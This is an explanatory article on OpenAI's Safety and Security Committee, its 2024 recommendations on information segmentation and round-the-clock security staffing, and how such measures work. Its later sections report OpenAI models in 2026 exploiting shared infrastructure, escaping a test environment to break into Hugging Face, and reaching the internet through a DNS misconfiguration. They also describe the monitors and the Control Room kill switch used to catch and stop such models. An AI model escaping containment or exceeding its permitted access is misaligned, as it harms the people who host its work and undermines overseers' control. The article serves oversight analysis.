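# OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and its 2024 security recommendations

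## Why OpenAI formed the committee and how it became an oversight body

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a small group of directors who oversee the company's safety and security. The board created the committee on 28 May 2024, included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and gave it 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards. On 16 September 2024, OpenAI announced that it was adopting the committee's recommendations and that the committee would continue as an oversight body without executives. Two of the recommendations were to separate internal information more strictly and to add staff to monitor OpenAI's systems around the clock.

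The committee's name covers two kinds of work. Safety, as AI developers use the word, concerns the harm a model might do, whether through its own behavior or through how people use it. Security concerns theft, intrusion and tampering, by outsiders or employees. Safety questions tend to become most pressing just before a release, when someone has to decide whether the model is fit to go ahead. Security has no equivalent moment because the systems need guarding every day, which makes it harder for part-time directors to supervise.

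### The board, the nonprofit and the model weights

A corporate board oversees the managers who run the business. Its directors hire and fire the chief executive, approve the largest decisions and ought to notice when something is going wrong. Because boards meet only occasionally, they assign particular subjects to committees of a few directors, who read the detailed reports, question the managers responsible and present their conclusions to the full board. Most large companies have an audit committee that does this for the accounts. A committee may only advise, or the board may delegate power to it, such as the power to block a decision. US listing rules keep managers off audit committees because those managers produced the accounts.

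OpenAI is unusual in being controlled by a nonprofit. It set up a for-profit arm in 2019, and Time wrote in September 2024 that a nonprofit with a "majority independent" board controlled that arm and had to keep it to OpenAI's mission. That mission is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most things, and to make sure that it is safe and widely useful. In November 2023 the board fired Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Employees and investors revolted, Altman soon returned, and the directors Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever resigned. In October 2025 OpenAI converted the for-profit arm into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints those directors,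 and the committee has formally belonged to the nonprofit's board since the conversion.

Much of what OpenAI has to secure is model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Training a model is very expensive, but the weights are stored as files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the training and without the restrictions OpenAI puts on its own service. OpenAI also has to protect the methods its researchers use to build and improve models. These are harder to secure because they appear in documents, code and ordinary conversations between colleagues.

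### Security disputes before May 2024

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details from an online forum where employees discussed the latest technology, according to two people familiar with the incident who spoke to The New York Times. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models. The Times broke the story more than a year later, in July 2024, and its report also ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

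Executives told staff about the theft at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. They did not tell the public, reasoning that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker had acted alone, not for a foreign state, and so posed no threat to national security. People outside OpenAI learned of the theft only through a leak.

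The importance of the theft is debatable. Some employees feared that China could do the same, and the theft made them question how seriously OpenAI took security. But the Times found little evidence that AI in 2024 posed a significant national security risk. Daniela Amodei, president of the rival developer Anthropic, told the paper that the theft of her company's latest technology would probably not greatly harm society. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, said that OpenAI had begun investing in security years before ChatGPT.

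Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI fired in the spring of 2024, gave a much worse account of the period. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in 2023 he had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, who mostly found it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he said, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. By his account, the directors pressed management about security, management was very unhappy that he had gone to the board, and human resources gave him a formal warning and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist.

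OpenAI said it fired Aschenbrenner for a leak. He said the leak was a brainstorming document on future safety and security measures, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. When he pressed OpenAI to identify the confidential part, he said, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. But he also said OpenAI told him he was being fired instead of warned again because of the earlier warning over the memo.

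OpenAI did not answer Transformer's request for comment on its article *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. The next month, OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns the employee had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". She said OpenAI disagreed with his description of its security, including his account of the forum theft, which it had dealt with and reported to the board before he joined.

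The forum theft may not have prompted Aschenbrenner to write to the board, although the Times correctly reports that he wrote after it. If OpenAI is right about when he joined, the theft can hardly be the incident he meant, since he places that incident some weeks after a memo he wrote as an employee. Patel's transcript once had a link at this point, but now has a footnote stating that the linked item was a different event. There may well have been another incident in 2023, whose nature is not public.

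It is Aschenbrenner's word against OpenAI's on why the company fired him. Bourgeois's statement does not address his narrower claim that he sent a security memo to directors and that management objected. Patel put management's case to him, that he had gone outside the chain of command, but then called it odd because the board is supposed to make sure that OpenAI keeps to its mission and so needs this kind of information. If Aschenbrenner had kept to the normal channels, the directors would have had only management's view of the security it was responsible for.

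OpenAI's best-known dispute by May 2024 was about safety. According to Lawfare, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team in July 2023 to find ways to keep AI systems under human control once they surpass human intelligence, and publicly pledged 20 percent of its computing resources to the team. Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. Both left in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, which then had about 25 people, according to Fortune (2024). Leike wrote on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Aschenbrenner, an original member of the team, said that OpenAI had decided not to keep the 20 percent pledge.

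According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its research teams, a change that had begun weeks earlier. Altman agreed with Leike that there was a lot more to do. In a longer reply, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. Axios noted that critics of such reorganizations think a dedicated team is the surest way for safety work to get resources and influence over decisions.

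The same month, OpenAI was also criticized for its exit paperwork. Time reported that it asked departing employees to promise not to criticize the company or else lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI later said it had never enforced the terms and would remove them. Aschenbrenner said he had refused to sign and given up close to a million dollars.

### The committee of 28 May 2024

Eleven days after Leike's thread, OpenAI (2024) announced the committee. It gave technical progress as the reason, saying that it had begun training its next frontier model, expected the result to bring it to "the next level of capabilities", and welcomed a robust debate. PBS observed that OpenAI did not mention the controversy. The announcement also left out the forum theft, which was not yet public. The timing makes it likely that the resignations contributed to the decision, though OpenAI has not said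 so.

The committee's job was to make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions. Its first task was to "evaluate and further develop" OpenAI's processes and safeguards over 90 days. The board would then review the recommendations, and OpenAI would publish an update on those it adopted, "in a manner that is consistent with safety and security".

Four directors led the committee, which also included five senior employees. OpenAI said it would also consult outside experts, including former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin. In June, Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, joined the board and the committee. That made ten members, six of whom worked for OpenAI. The third column below is an inference from the members' job titles.

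| Member | Position in mid-2024 | Own work under review | After 16 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Chairman of OpenAI's board | No management post | Left |
| Adam D'Angelo | Director; chief executive of Quora | No management post | Stayed |
| Nicole Seligman | Director; former general counsel of Sony | No management post | Stayed |
| Paul Nakasone (from June) | Director; retired general | No management post | Stayed |
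| Sam Altman | Director and chief executive | All of it, as head of the business | Left |
| Matt Knight | Head of Security | Protection of systems and data | Left |
| Aleksander Madry | Head of Preparedness | Assessment of dangerous capabilities | Left |
| Lilian Weng | Head of Safety Systems | Safeguards on models | Left |
| John Schulman | Head of Alignment Science | Research on aligning models with human intentions | Left |
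| Jakub Pachocki | Chief Scientist | The research program behind the models | Left |
| Zico Kolter | Director from August; Carnegie Mellon professor | No management post | Joined as chair |

The overlap was especially close on security. Until Nakasone joined, the only member whose job was security was Knight, who ran it at OpenAI, and Joyce, the outside adviser, was already advising the company on the subject. This arrangement had an advantage, since a 90-day review gives outsiders little time to learn how the systems work, and Knight knew where the weak points were. But he also had the most to lose from a finding that security had been poor, as Aschenbrenner had alleged.

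Reporters immediately questioned the committee's independence. PBS described it as "filled with company insiders", and IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024) cited a similar judgment from TechCrunch. SiliconANGLE (2024) wrote that the panel consisted entirely of insiders, which some observers thought could leave little or no independent oversight. Calling them all insiders is fair only if every director counts as one, since Taylor, D'Angelo and Seligman held no management jobs at OpenAI. Morris's *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Fortune, 2024) singled out Altman's role because he had dismantled the Superalignment team only weeks before.

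Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity expert, raised a different doubt in Dark Reading's *OpenAI Forms Another Safety Committee After Dismantling Prior Team* (2024). He welcomed the committee but found its benefit to society largely unclear, because a model can be safe and still be inaccurate, unfair or opaque. Changing the committee's members would not have addressed his concern, which was about how much its remit covered.

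### The announcement of 16 September 2024

The 90 days ran out on 26 August. That day Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, that nearly half of the staff who once worked on the long-term risks of AI had left in the past several months. Three weeks later came OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), which grouped the recommendations into five areas:

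1. **Independent governance:** the committee becomes an oversight committee of the board, with a new chair and no executives.
2. **Security measures:** more internal information segmentation, more staff for the security operations teams, and continued investment in protecting research and product infrastructure.
3. **Transparency:** OpenAI will look for more ways to explain its safety work, building on the system cards it publishes about its models' capabilities and risks.
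4. **Outside collaboration:** more independent testing of models, and joint work with government bodies such as the US and UK AI Safety Institutes.
5. **A unified framework:** one integrated set of safety and security criteria for model launches, which the committee approves.

Altman, Taylor and the five employees left the committee. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed, and Kolter, who directs the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University and had joined the board in August, became chair. OpenAI listed the new membership without mentioning the departures. In the Fortune article *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, Morris (2024) wrote that the removal was "seemingly" meant to address concerns about conflicts of interest. That explanation is sensible and fits the committee's first recommendation, but OpenAI did not give it as the reason.

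In May the committee could only make recommendations. When its membership changed in September, it was also given the job of overseeing model launches together with the full board, with authority to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. The announcement gave it no comparable power over security practices. OpenAI said the committee had already reviewed the safety criteria and test results for o1, its new reasoning model. At least part of that review presumably took place while Altman and his colleagues were still members.

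When the employees left the committee, it lost their inside knowledge. To replace it, OpenAI arranged for company leaders to brief the committee on safety evaluations, and for the committee to receive regular technical reports and have contact with representatives of the safety and security teams. Knight's department would now report to the committee instead of having a seat on it. This made the committee more independent, although its directors still depend on the people they oversee for most of their information.

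Critics thought the change did too little. Tech.co's *Sam Altman Leaves OpenAI's Safety Committee but Accountability Still Questioned* (2024) pointed out that the "independent" committee consisted of existing members of OpenAI's board. It also mentioned a July letter in which Senator Angus King and four colleagues urged OpenAI to honor its public promises on safety, and a later letter from former researchers who had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop its systems responsibly. Toner and McCauley, who had left the board after the attempt to remove Altman, had argued more generally in the Economist in May that this kind of self-regulation is unenforceable without outside oversight, so governments have to step in.

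These objections depend on what independence means. Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman did not work for OpenAI's management, which answers the complaint about people grading their own work. But they were directors of an organization that was seeking funds at a valuation that could reach $150 billion and might have to change its corporate structure to get them, according to a Reuters report cited by Time. Toner and McCauley doubted that any formally independent board could resist incentives of that size. They had some reason to, because they had sat on the board that fired OpenAI's chief executive and then had to take him back.

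OpenAI published its own summary of the review instead of the committee's report, so the public also has to take the review itself on trust. The summary mixes new commitments with work already under way. OpenAI wrote that the recommendations "include enhancements we have made", and that it was "pursuing" the segmentation and staffing measures, for which it gave no baseline, headcount or date. Readers cannot tell which measures the committee proposed and which Knight's department had already planned. OpenAI also did not say what problems the review had found, or whether it had looked at the 2023 theft or Aschenbrenner's complaints. In May, OpenAI had promised to report on the recommendations that the board adopted, so any that the board rejected would not appear.

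## What information segmentation is and what it protects

In its September 2024 announcement, OpenAI wrote only that it was pursuing "expanded internal information segmentation". It gave no baseline or date, and did not specify which information or staff the limits would cover or how anyone would measure the result. The word "expanded" implies that OpenAI was already separating some information, and a June 2024 post partly describes what was in place.

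Information segmentation means dividing data and systems so that each person or account can reach only what its work requires. No standard sets how finely a company must divide them to use the term. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, provides the clearest definitions of the parts of segmentation. Its guidance is voluntary for businesses, as the agency notes in *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*.

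Least privilege means giving users and the programs acting for them only the access they need for their assigned tasks. In *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, NIST distinguishes least privilege from information-flow control, which governs where data may travel, regardless of who is allowed to open it. For example, an engineer might have permission to read a file on a company server while the network blocks its transfer to the internet.

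Under zero trust, nobody is trusted just for being inside the company's network, so the system has to check each request separately. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, NIST compares the older approach to an airport, where passengers go through one checkpoint and then mix freely in the boarding area. NIST recommends making the trusted area as small as possible by moving the checks closer to whatever needs protecting.

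Many of NIST's controls have blanks for each organization to fill in. The control on reviewing people's access, for example, lets each organization decide how often to hold reviews and which roles to cover. OpenAI's four-word description omits the same kind of detail, so outsiders can tell what sort of measure it adopted but not how extensively.

### How a company segments its information

The work starts with an inventory. NIST advises surveying assets, users, data flows and ways of working before changing anything, because a system with incomplete knowledge tends to refuse legitimate requests and bring work to a halt. An AI company has at least four classes of information to sort:

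- **Model weights** are very large files that few people need to copy.
- **Training code** contains many of the company's methods, and engineers have to edit it every day.
- **Research plans** sit in documents and chat messages, and a reader can remember the important parts.
- **User data** belongs to other people, and support staff may need one customer's records without needing anyone else's.

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), published eight days after the board formed the committee, prioritized protecting unreleased model weights. It also listed "algorithmic secrets" as assets to protect.

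Next, the company decides who needs access to what information, usually by job or project. These roles are often too broad, because it is easier to give a new researcher access to everything than to work out which folders she needs. OpenAI had built a service called AccessManager that sends each access request to the approvers named in its policies. The service used GPT-4 to suggest narrower roles to people requesting access, and humans checked the suggestions. Access to sensitive resources expired after a set period unless someone renewed it, which helps when people change teams and forget to give up their old access.

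The limits then have to be built into the identity, network and storage systems. The identity system checks who is asking and whether that person's role permits the request. The network controls which machines can communicate, and OpenAI's research environment blocked outgoing traffic except to a list of approved destinations. Storage systems restrict access to the files, and at OpenAI more than one person had to approve access to the storage that held sensitive weights. The layers back one another up, so a thief who passes the identity check with a stolen password may still be unable to send the weights to his own server.

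Research rarely fits within such limits, so there have to be exceptions. OpenAI wrote that exceptions were vital in some cases, with "appropriate compensating controls" to make up for them. Even a reasonable exception weakens the segmentation, and a company that never ends its exceptions will gradually return to open access. NIST therefore wants organizations to review privileges periodically and remove those that people no longer need.

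Finally, the company records who opened, copied or changed what, and who altered the access rules. This log helps investigators discover a theft and work out how much the thief took, though it does not prevent one. NIST adds that the people who administer access should not also administer the audit, because they could cover up their own misuse.

The June 2024 post described how OpenAI protects its research supercomputers, which the 2023 hacker did not reach. OpenAI published nothing comparable about its internal messaging systems, which the hacker stole information from. "Expanded" could reasonably mean extending similar limits to documents and internal discussions, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

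### A worked example

This example uses invented figures, not OpenAI's. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff and 50 projects of equal size. If access is flat, every account can open every project. If the company instead limits each person to two projects, each project has 40 people. Ten further accounts belong to administrators, who can open everything to keep the systems running.

| Account the thief steals | Projects it opens | Share of all projects |
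|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account, flat access | 50 | 100% |
| Ordinary account, limited to two projects | 2 | 4% |
| Administrator's account, under either arrangement | 50 | 100% |

Segmentation cuts the damage from one ordinary stolen account by a factor of 25. It also makes a particular project harder to reach. Under flat access, any of the 1,000 ordinary accounts opens that project, but under the two-project rule, an account stolen at random has a 4 percent chance of opening it.

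That advantage shrinks if the thief steals more accounts. With ten ordinary accounts stolen at random, his chance of reaching the project rises to about one in three. If he can find out who works on it, he can target those 40 people directly. The 4 percent figure also doesn't reflect differences in the projects' value, and one of the two might be the company's next flagship model.

Segmentation does not reduce the access of administrators' accounts, and dividing ordinary staff among even smaller projects would not either. These accounts make up about 1 percent of the total, yet after segmentation they hold 500 of the 2,500 account-project pairings, or a fifth of all access. The company would do better to have fewer of them and to replace permanent access with temporary access that a second person approves. Someone who stole an administrator's account would then have little access until the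 second person agreed.

Software can have the same kind of access. If the company runs a search tool that can read all 50 projects, anyone who takes over the tool has as much access as an administrator, whatever the limits on staff. The same is true of an AI system with broad permissions, so an inventory that lists only employees would leave out both the tool and the AI system.

### Which thefts segmentation stops

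Segmentation helps most against an outsider who has stolen an employee's login. In an unsegmented network, the intruder can move from system to system until he finds something worth taking. NIST says that a properly implemented zero trust design should keep a compromised account from reaching resources outside its normal work. But an intruder who takes over a human resources employee's account and computer may still be able to open the employee database. NIST also warns that the tool holding the access rules is a target, because it shows which accounts are the most valuable to steal.

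A spying employee is harder to stop, because she needs no stolen login for the projects she works on. Segmentation still limits her to those projects, which in the example means 4 percent instead of everything, but her spying there can look like her work. Requiring several people to approve access to the weights helps, since she would have to deceive or recruit a colleague. Limits on outgoing traffic also help, because the weights are large files and copying them out should be easy to notice.

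Neither measure does much to protect research methods, because an employee can memorize the idea behind a better training technique. Segmentation can protect such methods only by reducing the number of people who learn them, and those people can still disclose them.

An executive who can change the rules poses a different problem. NIST warns that an administrator with access to the rules could make unapproved changes, and asks organizations to log and audit all such changes. But an executive may not need to use the system himself. He can tell the administrator to grant him access, appoint an approver who is more likely to agree, or lift a restriction he thinks is slowing the company down. All of this could go through the proper process and look legitimate in the log.

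Segmentation does not stop this and may even help him, since he becomes one of the few people who can see into every compartment. The check has to come from someone he does not manage, and at OpenAI that is supposed to be the board and its committee. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, company leaders approve or reject the safeguards that an internal advisory group recommends, and the committee oversees those decisions. The committee is therefore most useful for security where segmentation is weakest, provided it learns of changes to the rules.

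### What segmentation costs, and what it can hide

Strict limits slow people down because staff have to wait for approvals, and two teams may solve the same problem without knowing it. NIST accepts that some security is not worth the burden it creates. A company could cut a resource off from the network entirely and let people use it only at a connected terminal, but NIST calls this disproportionately restrictive in most cases.

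In August 2026, OpenAI tightened the isolation of the systems in which it trains and tests models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a significant number of research workloads were still on hold. These effects came from a wider set of security changes, so they do not show how dividing information among staff affects research. On that question there is only press reporting. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) and The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* relayed a Financial Times report, based on unnamed people close to OpenAI, that only staff with clearance could discuss projects such as o1. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* said this practice, known as "information tenting", had frustrated some teams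 and slowed collaboration. OpenAI had finished o1 by the time it announced the recommendation, so if the report is right, this secrecy began before the measure meant to expand it.

A more serious objection is that segmentation hides misuse as well as secrets. If a team skips a safety test or uses customer data without permission, the people best placed to notice may be engineers from a neighboring team who happen to see the files. Segmentation would block their access to those files, making the misuse harder to discover.

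OpenAI relies on its employees in this way. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and EU rules on advanced AI, lists "employee escalation" among the ways the company may learn of an AI safety incident. If only the security department had known about the incident Aschenbrenner described, he would have had much less to tell the directors.

How strong the objection is depends on what the company restricts. Limiting who can copy the weights hides almost nothing from colleagues, who can still know that the model exists, how it did in testing and what people are worried about. A company can do this without limiting who may know about the model at all, which would hide a great deal, and OpenAI's four words could describe either policy. Restricting access to research methods does create a conflict, because the documents a rival would most like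 to read may also be the ones in which a colleague would spot a problem.

The usual reply is to have independent reviewers who can see across the compartments watch for problems. They would have access to the logs and, where necessary, the work itself. They would not report to the managers whose projects they examine, and employees could bring them concerns without breaking the secrecy rules. NIST's separation of duties provides part of this by keeping the people who grant access from also running the audit.

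This reply is good but incomplete, because a log records that someone opened a file but seldom why, and it doesn't show that a team left out a test. A reviewer who reads only access records will catch a thief more easily than a reckless project leader. Catching the project leader takes enough technical skill to judge the work and enough time to do it, and there will always be fewer reviewers than there were colleagues who could see the work before segmentation. Reviewers' accounts also become very attractive to steal. Segmentation with independent reviewers is probably safer than flat access, but reviewers who answer to the chief executive would do little about misuse by the company's leadership.

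### What OpenAI has disclosed since September 2024

OpenAI has written about access controls several times since the announcement, mostly in general terms. In February 2025, its *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* mentioned "strict access controls" and penetration testing, in which hired attackers look for weaknesses, to protect its training environments and "high value algorithmic secrets". *Security on the Path to AGI*, published the next month, promised zero trust designs and advanced access controls for future projects such as Stargate, OpenAI's data-center program, but did not mention internal segmentation by name or refer back to the recommendation. In a paper on security for its OpenAI for Countries program, OpenAI wrote that monitoring, auditing and governance kept access "tightly controlled and rigorously enforced".

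The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published after the 2025 restructuring, is more specific. OpenAI says it protects unreleased weights with encryption, detailed logs and approval by several people. Only authorized staff can reach the model's parameters through software interfaces, and OpenAI regularly reviews the access controls and limits the rate of access. It also screens and trains employees and contractors and watches for unusual activity.

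OpenAI already required several people to approve access to model weights in June 2024, so that control is not evidence that segmentation expanded. The regular reviews and rate limits do not appear in the June 2024 post and may be either new or newly disclosed. The framework names model weights, training data and customer data as critical assets. It does not name research plans or training methods, though OpenAI presents the list as examples.

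The August 2026 post describes the most concrete changes. OpenAI reported that its own models had exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure during an incident that July. The company then removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, meaning permanent account access. It isolated risky workloads so that breaking into one would not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. It also said it was improving its ability to collect and monitor security logs.

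These are segmentation measures, though OpenAI does not call them that, and they are better evidence than any of the earlier statements. They also show that almost two years after the recommendation, OpenAI still had shared services and standing privileges that it thought worth removing. That does not prove that it had neglected the recommendation, because the obvious danger in 2024 was a person stealing secrets, whereas the 2026 changes mainly concern software, including code written by the models, escaping the environment where it runs. OpenAI could have greatly limited what its staff can see without addressing that second risk, but it has not said whether it limited staff access to that extent.

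Better evidence would not require OpenAI to publish a map of its defenses. The following would show whether it carried out the recommendation:

- **Scope:** which classes of information the limits cover, and in particular whether they cover documents and internal messages.
- **Reach:** how many accounts could read unreleased weights in September 2024 and how many can now, with the number of projects that a typical account opens at each date.
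- **Permanent privileges:** how many people and programs hold administrator-level access all the time.
- **Exceptions:** how many are open, how old they are and who approved them.
- **Tests:** how far outside testers get when they start with an ordinary employee's account.
- **Logs:** which systems they cover, who keeps them and whether that person answers to the people whose access they record.
- **Audits:** which systems the outside auditors examined. OpenAI cites ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 audits, two common forms of security assurance, but does not say whether they covered its research environment.

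OpenAI probably has some of this already. In March 2025 it said that the security firm SpecterOps was running simulated attacks across its corporate, cloud and production systems, which should show how far an intruder can get from one account. OpenAI has good reason to keep the results confidential, since they would help the next intruder, but it could brief the committee confidentially without the same risk. The number of accounts that can read the weights is less sensitive. A thief would learn little from hearing that it had fallen from 200 to 60, for example, and directors who are not engineers could see from those figures that something had changed.

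## Round-the-clock security operations, staffing and threat sharing

Segmentation limits what an intruder can reach, but staff still have to detect the intrusion. In September 2024, OpenAI said it was seeking "additional staffing" to "deepen" its round-the-clock security teams, and "continued investment" in protecting its research and product infrastructure. The word "deepen" implies that these teams already existed, and OpenAI described the infrastructure work as ongoing, so only the extra staff would have been new. OpenAI was also "carefully evaluating" a center through which AI companies could share information about threats, but had not committed to creating one.

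### How a security operations team works

The security team starts by copying the separate logs from laptops, network equipment, cloud storage and the identity system into one place so that it can search them together. Missing logs are dangerous because an analyst can mistake them for a lack of activity.

In November 2025 OpenAI lost customers' audit logs for part of its developer platform when it split a large service into smaller ones and set up one of them incorrectly. An unrelated fault disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alert for a drop in the number of logs. It learned of the problem from a customer and opened an incident on 19 February 2026, about three months later. These probably weren't the logs that OpenAI's own analysts use, but any security team can lose records like this unless it has an alert for when they stop arriving.

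The team also writes detection rules, which raise an alert when the logs match a suspicious pattern. A rule might flag an account that logs in from two countries within an hour, or one that suddenly copies hundreds of gigabytes from the storage holding model weights. OpenAI monitors its own models with a more elaborate sequence of checks. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that activation probes first look for patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then review its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the whole transcript to judge whether a person needs to step in.

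Many alerts are false alarms, so analysts have to sort them, a process called triage. If an engineer logs in from Lisbon, for example, an analyst checks whether she is there on holiday and closes the alert if she is. This takes time, so staffing partly determines how sensitive the detection rules can be. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rules check 50,000 events a day and flag 1 percent of them, and that each alert takes ten minutes. The 500 alerts would need about 83 hours of work a day, but three analysts on duty at all times would provide only 72. The team could hire more people, automate some of the checking or make the rules less sensitive. The last option costs the least, but the rules may then miss a real attack.

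When an alert looks real, the analyst escalates it to responders who can investigate further and have the authority to interrupt people's work. The company should decide in advance who may shut down what, because an analyst on the night shift will hesitate to stop an expensive training run without clear permission. OpenAI has separate response plans for AI safety and cybersecurity incidents. A model that breaks out of its test environment could fall under both, so the people running the plans need to agree on who takes charge.

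Containment means stopping the damage, for example by disabling an account, disconnecting a machine or canceling stolen credentials. The timing can be difficult because acting at once may alert an intruder before responders know which other accounts he has, but waiting lets him keep stealing. Containment may also involve protecting what he might want next. RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри* reported that OpenAI had temporarily isolated an internal prototype, encrypted its weights and restricted access to it.

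After an incident, the team reviews what happened, fixes the weakness and writes rules to catch the same method next time. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* calls for investigating each incident's root cause, scope and impact, then making longer-term fixes. OpenAI may also conduct a written retrospective "if needed".

### Time to detect and time to respond

Time to detect is measured from the start of an intrusion to the alert. Time to respond is measured from the alert to containment, although some companies measure only until a person starts investigating. A company can therefore report a shorter response time just by choosing the earlier endpoint.

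On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training used a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address system, to get online. According to times OpenAI published, reported in ANI's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Human review therefore began within 18 minutes, but that figure doesn't include the time it took to contain the breach. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days.

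The other published time comes from a simulation. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors on that test. It later replayed the recorded activity with its new monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its responders would have had time to intervene. Thirty hours is enough to stop a test, but OpenAI already knew what the monitors had to find, and the replay could not show whether an analyst would have taken the alert seriously.

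Tests by outsiders are better evidence. According to RBC-Ukraine, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's safeguards and found a number of vulnerabilities. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents of models misbehaving, the earliest from October 2025. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company blamed them partly on a lack of security controls to catch them.

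To respond faster, OpenAI built a central system for stopping research jobs, which it introduced on 9 November 2026 in *Control Room*. Each job that uses a model gets an identification number. Whenever the job needs output, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether that number is still authorized. When a monitoring system cancels the job, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of data that helps handle the many requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

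OpenAI put this control in the software that runs the models because researchers constantly change the code for individual jobs. A job is therefore checked even if its author forgot to include the check. If Control Room goes down, the software refuses all requests. This is safer than letting jobs run unchecked, but a fault could halt research across the company.

The 35 seconds start only when a monitor or a person decides to intervene, so Control Room doesn't speed up detection, which may have taken up to 15 minutes in the September breach. Stopping a model's output also doesn't undo what the model has already done, and a program it has launched might keep running until responders shut it down too. OpenAI has published times only for models, not for how quickly its team would notice a person using a stolen password.

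### Why outsiders cannot check "additional staffing"

Analysts work in shifts, and keeping one seat occupied all week takes 24 × 7 = 168 hours. A full-time employee is paid for 40 hours a week, but if a fifth of that goes on leave and training, she is at her desk for only 32. The number of people needed for each seat is therefore:

168 / (40 × 0.8) = 5.25

Three seats need 15.75 people, or about 16. If each of the three daily shifts overlaps the next by half an hour for handover, each seat needs 178.5 hours a week, and three seats need about 17 people. These figures cover only the analysts watching for alerts, not the engineers who write detection rules or the specialists who investigate serious incidents.

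The same number of new hires can therefore make very different amounts of difference. In this example, a company hires three analysts and needs 5.25 people for each seat:

| Analysts before | Analysts after | Seats covered all week before | Seats covered all week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 | 19 | 3 | 3 |

In every row, the company can truthfully say that it has added staff. But the team that grows from two to five still can't quite keep one seat filled around the clock, and the team of 16 gains help on busy shifts but not a fourth full seat. If the company also doubles the number of systems it runs, a slightly larger security team may watch each one less closely than before.

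OpenAI did not disclose the size of its team in September 2024 or a target size, so outsiders cannot tell which row it resembles. The *Frontier Governance Framework* does not give a team size either. It lists round-the-clock "incident response capabilities" (misprinted as "27/7/365"), which a company could provide by having people on call at home. However, the September 2026 breach happened on a Sunday and drew a response in three minutes, which suggests that someone was on duty rather than on call, at least for alerts about the most advanced models.

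Headcount is also an imperfect measure, because good software can replace some of the analysts' work. The committee could learn more by asking for the median times to detect and respond, the share of alerts that nobody reviewed and the number of positions staffed overnight. It would need the same figures for September 2024 to judge whether the team had improved.

### What the team can see of insiders, and of its own bosses

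Monitoring staff can catch an employee who downloads a thousand documents the week before she resigns or sends files to a personal account. It is much less useful against a spy who opens only the files her job requires, and if she photographs her screen, there may be no trace of it in the logs.

Monitoring can also discourage employees from reporting problems. An employee selling secrets could trigger the same alert as one sending a safety document to outside researchers, which Aschenbrenner said he had done. The company needs rules on what analysts may look for and who sees the results, or employees will reasonably suspect that security staff are there to find critics.

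Administrators are harder to monitor than ordinary employees because they may be able to switch off logging or delete records. A company can reduce this risk by immediately copying logs to storage that its administrators cannot alter, and by alerting someone outside their team when a system stops sending logs. Analysts should not have sole control of that storage.

Technical controls cannot solve the problem of analysts having to monitor their own superiors. An analyst who finds that the head of security has opened files without a good reason may have to report this to that same person, who also decides whether she gets promoted. She needs someone to report to outside that chain of command, such as internal auditors or the committee, and protection from retaliation if she does.

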